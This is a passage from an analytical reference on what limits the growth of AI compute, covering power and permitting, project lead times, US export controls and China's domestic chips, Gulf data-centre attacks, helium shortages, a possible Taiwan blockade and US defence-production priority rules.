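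Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, while all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. He thinks the country will probably meet that demand. American generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand, so the lack of growth doesn't show that builders can't add more.

Power has therefore delayed some sites and pushed companies towards gas, but it hadn't pulled the largest-site record below its trend by late 2026.

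### State and local limits

A local government can block a data centre by refusing a permit, however well funded the project is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, lists permitting rules, political opposition and the grid as tightening constraints in the United States.

Electricity bills are one source of opposition to data centres. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some in the industry instead blame the regional grid operator's forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices often rose less in the states with the most data centres than in the country as a whole.

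Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site, but neighbours may object to the pollution. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

Some places have adopted moratoria that temporarily stop new data-centre projects. Lawsuits now claim that these moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in *FP Week in Review 46*. A moratorium can delay a project even if a court later strikes it down.

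The Democrats' victories in the November 2026 congressional elections changed investors' expectations but not the rules. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and it would need a two-thirds vote in each house to pass a limit over a presidential veto. States and counties can act sooner, since they control most permits for land and buildings.

A pause on grid approvals would matter most in Texas. Epoch AI tracks 15 large sites there, more than twice as many as in any other state. Companies chose Texas for its natural gas and lighter regulation, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A pause would remove part of that appeal. It would mostly affect later projects, since sites that already have a connection could keep running. Some of the others could generate their own power. Large sites take one to three years to build, so a pause that began in late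 2026 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029.

On the trend used earlier in this reference, the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Texas has about 15% of the sites Epoch AI tracks. If it also had 15% of the compute due to open in some year, and none of it opened, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.3 instead. Texas and Ohio together account for a third of the power in Keenable's census, and losing a third of the year's additions would reduce the growth factor to 2.0. Both figures assume that nobody builds elsewhere instead, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

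Companies could move some projects to other states fairly easily, but moving them abroad would be harder. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less compute than New Carlisle.

### Do larger projects slow the growth of compute?

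In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a newsletter for Epoch AI that compute growth would probably slow even without a crash or new laws. Their argument is about lead times, and it goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how much money a far larger stock of compute would earn, so investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and look at the returns before paying for the next.
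2. They can't see those returns until the lab has built the computers, trained a model and released it.
3. Each increase runs into a slower kind of construction, so investors wait longer each time.

| Investment by one lab | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
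| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay the cluster until about 2035.

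At 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the first tenfold increase takes a year longer and the second takes two years longer, yearly growth falls to 1.8 times and then 1.6. These results are sensitive to the length of the delay, and the article gives inconsistent figures for it. A later passage puts the delay at eight months and says that four is plausible. Yearly growth during the first tenfold increase would then fall to 1.9 times with an eight-month delay, or 2.0 with a four-month delay.

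The two Colossus sites fit the claim that larger projects take longer. xAI built the first, with just over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Colossus 2 had about 15 times as much compute in late November 2026, 21 months after the first entry in Epoch AI's timeline for the site. That is about 1.2 extra years per tenfold increase in compute, slightly more than Edelman and Ho estimated. But Colossus 2 opened in stages, and its first 280,000 H100-equivalents were running within eight months.

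Other sites have progressed faster than feared. Hyperion was expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects its first phase for early 2028. Abilene was meant to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, and came very close.

There is less evidence for the claim that investors wait for returns. Builders broke ground at Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion before the sites due in 2026 were finished. Lenders financed Anthropic's TPUs based on an expansion plan several times larger than its revenue. If companies start the next project without waiting for returns, the extra year lengthens each tenfold increase once, but the delays don't accumulate. Growth would then settle at 1.8 times a year instead of continuing to fall.

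Labs can also avoid longer construction times by using more sites. Anthropic has compute at New Carlisle, at both Colossus sites and at several smaller ones. Ten one-gigawatt campuses needn't take longer to build than one if there are enough workers and parts. But spreading out doesn't help with chip factories, which are the slowest item in Edelman and Ho's table, and every lab depends on the same few factories.

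Their forecast concerns the next decade, so one year of fast building can't refute it. They also expected labs to keep enlarging training runs for a year or two by giving training a larger share of compute, which would hide the effect on models at first.

The waiting they described could return in a downturn. Lenders who had lost money would want to see revenue from one site before paying for the next, as Oracle's promise to limit new borrowing already suggests. Most large sites due in 2027 are already under construction, so if companies stopped starting new ones in early 2027, the drop in openings would come mainly in 2028 and 2029. Once funding returned, replacement sites would take another two or three years to open, unless builders could finish half-built sites or fill empty ones with chips.

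## Export controls and the split between American and Chinese supply

American developers sometimes lack the powered data-centre space to run the chips they have. Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but too few chips, largely because the United States restricts what they can buy. US rules also cover the memory and machines that Chinese companies need to make their own chips and, since November 2026, the computing power they rent abroad.

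### The American rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. (Lawyers call it BIS, but it has no connection with the Bank for International Settlements.)

The oldest rules, from October 2022, cover accelerators. They use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. Since 2023, a score of 4,800 or more has put a chip in the most tightly controlled group, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Chips that score as low as 1,600 can also need a licence if they have high performance per square millimetre. Otherwise a seller could get round the limit by joining many small chips together.

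In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* expanded the controls on chipmaking. A foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made in another country if the maker used American technology. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the change added two such rules and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from South Korea. The stated aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

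Foundries, which make chips for other companies, have to check whose designs they are making. Epoch AI reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and packaging companies. A further rule in November 2026 requires a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the government has approved or authorised the designer. Designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, can't get authorised status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

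### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives a threshold of about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and access through an intermediary also counts. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed, if it starts renting them to a Chinese company on this scale.

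This limit is tiny by frontier standards. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe. Even counting each Blackwell as only one H100, that would be more than ten times the limit. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever uses them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Oracle could therefore ship chips to its own sites in these countries, but it would apparently still need permission to serve Tencent on that scale. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

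The rule allows large rentals under licence. The government reviews applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the effect depends on how many it approves. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

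Enforcement relies heavily on suppliers. If a data-centre operator won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The government can also put a company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from American suppliers. It has listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. Congress may go further. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, but the bill had been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* appeared.

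### What Nvidia sells to China

Nvidia designed a weaker accelerator, the H20, for the Chinese market, but in April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for that too. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its total H20 sales fell to about $650 million, from about $4.65 billion in the previous quarter, when they were 14% of its revenue from data-centre computing. Other customers made up for nearly all of the loss, and revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1%. It was still 50% higher than a year earlier.

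Since January 2026 the government has been willing to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* lists the conditions: the exporter must show that American buyers won't lose out, the Chinese customer must adopt procedures to prevent violations, and the chips must go through independent testing in the United States.

Nvidia's sales in China seem to have stayed small. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in May 2026 that the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. According to an opinion column carried by HeadTopics, Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling H200s in China, but this needs confirmation.

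Chinese companies have turned to gaming and workstation cards, which are weak enough to export. They bought more than a million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. They have also ordered more than 6 million of a newer card, the RTX Pro 5500, at least twice as many as Nvidia reportedly can make in 2027. These cards are mostly useful for simpler work, such as reading a prompt before a model starts to answer.

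Nvidia has also limited how much business its cloud customers can do with Chinese firms, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's account of that report says at least 51% of a cloud company's services must go to non-Chinese firms. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* says 51% of revenue, which would be a stricter limit if Chinese customers pay higher rents. Both say Nvidia made the demand verbally and that it applies worldwide, but only to new agreements. TechRadar dates it to the summer. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the demand, so the evidence comes from unnamed people in the industry, including a Singapore-based provider who said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

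For most large data centres, the government's November rule is now tighter than Nvidia's quota. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under the quota, but only about 760 without a licence under the rule.

### China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives nearly the same figure for 2025 and puts 2024 production at 507,000. Production has grown quickly, but the chips are weak. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million chips as 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia.

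The memory in these chips shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign supply:

| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI estimates the stockpile as follows:

1. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the American ban took effect. Huawei got perhaps 80% of them, or 10.4 million.
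2. Chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in faulty packages.
3. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, at eight stacks each.
4. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000.

The smuggling estimate is speculative, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But the stockpile should run out in 2026 whether or not the estimate is right. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. It will probably make more, since it can keep smuggling HBM or use ordinary memory.

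Growth in Chinese HBM supply will narrow Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute by less than its lead in memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can give Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Nvidia would then still be producing about 100 times as much compute as Huawei.

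Chip factories are the other limit. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 26% of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

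A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect density. This is probably why Huawei shrank the 950's two dies to about 400 square millimetres each.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for generating answers, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. Training models on Huawei's chips is harder. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

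Tom's Hardware puts China's 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million chips, including those from Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon and about a million made overseas. It puts demand at well over 5 million.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to study a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site had 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 reached 1.475 million H100-equivalents later that month, which lowered Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Another building at Horinger, due in December, should bring the share back to 7%.

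Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's power capacity and gets about 40% as much compute from each megawatt. It could compensate by using more electricity if it had enough chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the Ascend 910C has 76% of an H100's performance. At that level, matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.9 million 910Cs, more than all the accelerators Huawei will make in 2026.

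The power estimate is plausible, since Epoch AI checked it against the site's substation and backup generators. The number of chips is less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation.

Comparing the two largest sites also makes China look further behind than it is. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, so China's share is about a seventh of America's.

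### Gallium, rare earths and other materials

China can retaliate by restricting raw materials. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for seven rare earths since April 2025. It also banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025.

An accelerator's processor is mostly silicon, so these controls affect the equipment around it more directly. Manufacturers use gallium in power-conversion chips and in the lasers that send data between servers, and germanium in optical fibre. Rare earths go into the magnets in hard drives and cooling fans, and into compounds for polishing wafers. Silicon power chips can replace gallium ones, though they are less efficient, and solid-state drives, which don't need magnets, can replace hard drives. Manufacturers also use small enough amounts of these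 materials to keep stocks. New sources take longer to develop. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and companies would have to build plants to recover it.

A shortage of a cheap material could still hold up an expensive data centre, as a shortage of memory has. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so any shortages weren't severe enough to stop rapid growth. A complete break in trade would probably hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in semiconductor supply.

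### Effects on Chinese and American labs

Chinese labs have less compute than they want. In October a B300 system sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Both press accounts call it a rack, but at that price it is probably a single server. Buyers wouldn't pay nearly five times the normal price if they could easily get permission to import one or rent one abroad.

The price also shows that some chips are getting past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of the country's compute. Trade records support part of this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

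ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8–4.8 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a later figure of 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027. Both of the institute's totals include capacity rented abroad, which it expects to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. It made this forecast before the November rule, so the table shows what would happen if rentals grew less and every other source grew as forecast.

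| Rented capacity in 2027 | China's total compute | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows to 2.8 million, as forecast | 8.8 million | 1.9 times |
| Stays at 1 million | 7.0 million | 1.5 times |
| Falls to zero | 6.0 million | 1.3 times |

China would fall further behind in every case, because the world's compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Losing rented overseas capacity could hurt frontier training disproportionately, since many Chinese companies use it for their most advanced work.

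Chinese labs would probably lose less in model quality than in compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much compute for training, which would normally put them 13 months ahead, but that their actual lead is about 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, cutting China's compute from 8.8 million to 6 million would put its labs about two months further behind, or one month if distillation again made up half the gap.

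American labs gain some of the chips that China can't buy, though not many. If Chinese companies had bought 3 million H200s in 2026, they would have taken about 13% of Nvidia's output for the year, measured by compute. At the recent growth rate, an extra 13% equals about seven weeks of growth. The workstation cards that China buys instead don't use HBM, so they compete less for the memory that accelerators need.

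The controls therefore affect who gets compute much more than how much the world has. While chips are scarce, other buyers take the ones China can't buy. In an American bust, those buyers might not want them, and the controls would keep Chinese labs from buying much of the surplus, which would give manufacturers another reason to cut production.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its own industry?

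The case for the controls rests mainly on the gap in output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since that many H200s would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. But the council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's, which seems much too strong. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5 times in 2027, Huawei would have to produce about 33 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to reach half of it, which is still far more than it could manage.

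Huang, who would like to sell chips to China, has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI because it can connect many weaker chips and has plenty of energy to run them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that most chips China makes are for things like cars and washing machines, and that China can't make enough AI chips to make up for their weakness. Horinger supports that reply.

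The stronger objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. More Chinese labs now use Huawei's Ascend chips, and their complaints help Huawei improve its software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The memory maker CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month by 2028.

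Banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while banning HBM and lithography machines limits how many chips it can make. Huawei doesn't currently need more customers, because Chinese demand far exceeds supply. Extra sales can help pay for new factories, but they can't make up for its shortage of HBM this year. The argument that bans push Chinese buyers to Huawei is therefore a better reason to allow sales of chips than sales of HBM or chipmaking tools.

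Nobody can observe how fast CXMT and Huawei would have expanded without the controls. China's government also has its own reasons to replace American chips. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic chips. That rule would shut Nvidia out of part of the Chinese market even if the United States lifted every restriction.

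Domestic substitutes could still make a large difference to Chinese labs by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case, where China's memory industry devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM by the end of that year. This would be 14–20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

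Huawei expects to stack processor dies on top of each other in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. American controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of those machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

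## War, military priority and national claims on chips

Export controls mostly change who gets chips, whereas a war could reduce the total supply. Governments can also claim chips for their armed forces or buy them for national projects. So far the confirmed damage to the world's computing power has been small, although Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026 and the same war cut off almost a third of the world's helium supply. A blockade of Taiwan would be far more serious.

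### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Each availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, so a fault in one shouldn't stop the others. This protects customers less well against an air raid than against fires and power cuts, because a raid can hit several zones at once.

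In April AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months and stopped billing customers there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). The same month, a second zone failed in Bahrain, taking that whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Iranian state media claim that a later missile strike "destroyed" the Bahrain site (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*), but AWS did not say so in its September statement.

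Iran's attacks on cloud facilities did little harm to frontier AI. AI data centres tend to be much larger than the facilities Iran hit, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. AWS's revenue also kept growing quickly after the attacks.

The attacks may matter more for what companies build next. In May 2025 the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data-centre complex, and officials said OpenAI would eventually take 20% of it. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease in September 2026, according to people familiar with the project. OpenAI didn't comment, and the war may not be the only reason. But Microsoft is still building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft and Amazon still plan to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026.

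A small risk of attack can cancel out the Gulf's advantage in cheap energy. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. If a one-gigawatt site has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss is at least $1 billion a year. Electricity for a typical site of that size costs about $0.6 billion a year, so even free electricity wouldn't make up for the risk. Emirati officials have suggested building underground or placing drone defences nearby, which would reduce the risk but raise the cost.

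### Helium and gas

Chipmakers use helium for cooling and to find leaks, and have no good substitute for it. Most helium is a by-product of natural gas, so when attacks forced QatarEnergy to stop producing liquefied natural gas on 2 March, the shutdown disrupted about 30% of the world's helium supply, according to Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026). Taiwan looked especially exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

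Helium spot prices rose 40–100% within weeks, according to TrendForce. The China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of semiconductor components, said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others (Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026)).

But the helium shortage didn't visibly reduce chip output. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on semiconductor sales or production after ten weeks. Hutcheson had predicted this in March, so he had some reason to play down the shortage, but TSMC's accounts support his finding. The company's revenue rose 12% in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20%.

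Recycling helps to explain this. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only 10–20%. If it depended on Qatar as much as Taiwan as a whole did, losing all Qatari supply would have removed 9–18% of the helium it uses. Its finance chief said in April that it also had stocks and other suppliers (Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026)). GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to lower its quarterly profit margins by about half a percentage point.

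Countries then began to compete for the remaining supply. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026). By then the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

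A fuel shortage would be harder to manage than a helium shortage, because a chip factory can store and recycle helium but needs electricity all the time. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reassuring TSMC's customers, but Taiwan did keep its chip factories running while Qatar's gas exports were disrupted. A blockade would be much more severe, because it would stop fuel from every supplier at once.

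### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

Most published estimates measure the damage to the whole economy:

| Estimate | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | American output falls 11%, China's 16% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the United States and China over Taiwan | World loses $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of GDP, in the first year |
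| Earlier estimates cited in press reports | Blockade | Losses of more than $2 trillion, before other countries react |

The rows come from Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), Al-Eqtisadiah's *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار* and Fakti.bg's *Blockade of Taiwan Strait Could Paralyze Global Economy*.

To estimate the loss of AI chips, we need to know how many come from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics says the island makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives 92%, based on research from 2021. The two sources probably define "advanced" differently, and the older figure predates production at TSMC's plant in Arizona.

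The higher figure is probably the better guide for accelerators. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, and The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* notes that even chips made in America have to go to Taiwan for packaging. An Arizona factory untouched by a blockade might therefore still be unable to finish its chips.

On the recent trend, the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold in a year. If a blockade removed 62% of a year's new chips, the stock would grow about 1.6-fold. If it removed 90%, the stock would grow by only 15%. The effect would take some months to appear, while owners installed the chips they had already received, and after that companies would have to rely mostly on their existing chips.

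Memory could run short as well. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut South Korea's GDP by 23%, more than twice the fall it expects in China.

### How quickly other factories could replace Taiwan's

A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new generation of chips takes five to seven years, including the time to develop the technology (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Rebuilding capacity for existing chips could be faster, although many of the engineers who know how to do it live in Taiwan.

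TSMC is already adding some replacement capacity outside Taiwan. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, which will pay for more wafer factories and for packaging, and it is adding factories for its 3-nanometre process in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan. But it is building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan over the next several years, so the island will remain the centre of production. Taiwan has also long insisted that TSMC introduce its newest technology there first.

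Replacing the factories wouldn't be enough. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems rely on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Taiwanese investment in America is unlikely to make enough difference in time to matter for AI competition, according to the same source, partly because of shortages of workers and water.

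If a war cut the output of new chips by 90% for three years, the world's stock of compute would grow 1.45-fold in that time, an increase that normally takes about five months. This calculation ignores chips that wear out, and it may overstate the loss because Samsung and Intel would have a strong incentive to convert their factories to AI chips.

### How likely is it?

According to The Straits Times, the American intelligence community's latest unclassified assessment is that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within a decade. Fakti.bg reports that a blockade, a quarantine or an inspection regime seems more likely than an invasion because it carries less immediate military risk. An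 inspection regime might only delay shipments, not stop them.

People disagree about whether AI makes a conflict over Taiwan more likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) studied role-playing games about AI competition. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wants Taiwan for reasons much older than AI. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using overseas foundries, including TSMC, to make advanced chips, which would make little sense if they were counting on capturing TSMC's factories. The possible ban seems like better evidence than the games, which show what players find plausible.

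It is also unclear whether a war over Taiwan would set back Western or Chinese AI more. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that an invasion would damage Western AI much more, since the West would lose its source of new chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* agrees that a war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less, but predicts that China would gain little because it would struggle to get TSMC's staff to cooperate. The United States would also keep its existing compute, which is roughly seven times China's, while Huawei's entire output for 2026 would add only about a fifth to China's stock. Even if American companies received no new chips, China would need several years of rapid growth in its own chipmaking to catch up.

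### Military priority

In the United States, the armed forces can move ahead of commercial customers without a war. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give priority to orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and a Commerce Department regulation sets out how this works:

1. An authorised agency, usually the Defense Department, marks an order with a rating. A DX order is the most urgent and comes before a DO order, which comes before any unrated commercial order.
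2. The supplier normally has to accept the order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can.
3. It delays commercial orders if that is the only way to deliver on time.
4. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so they have to give priority to the parts.

The Act also protects the supplier from damages if it breaks a commercial contract to comply, so a cloud company that lost its place in the queue would have little chance of compensation.

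These powers bind Nvidia, Micron and TSMC's American subsidiary, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK hynix's in South Korea. The government could therefore claim finished Nvidia chips more easily than speed up their production. The Act also allows the president to allocate materials across the civilian market, but only if he finds that they are scarce and essential to defence.

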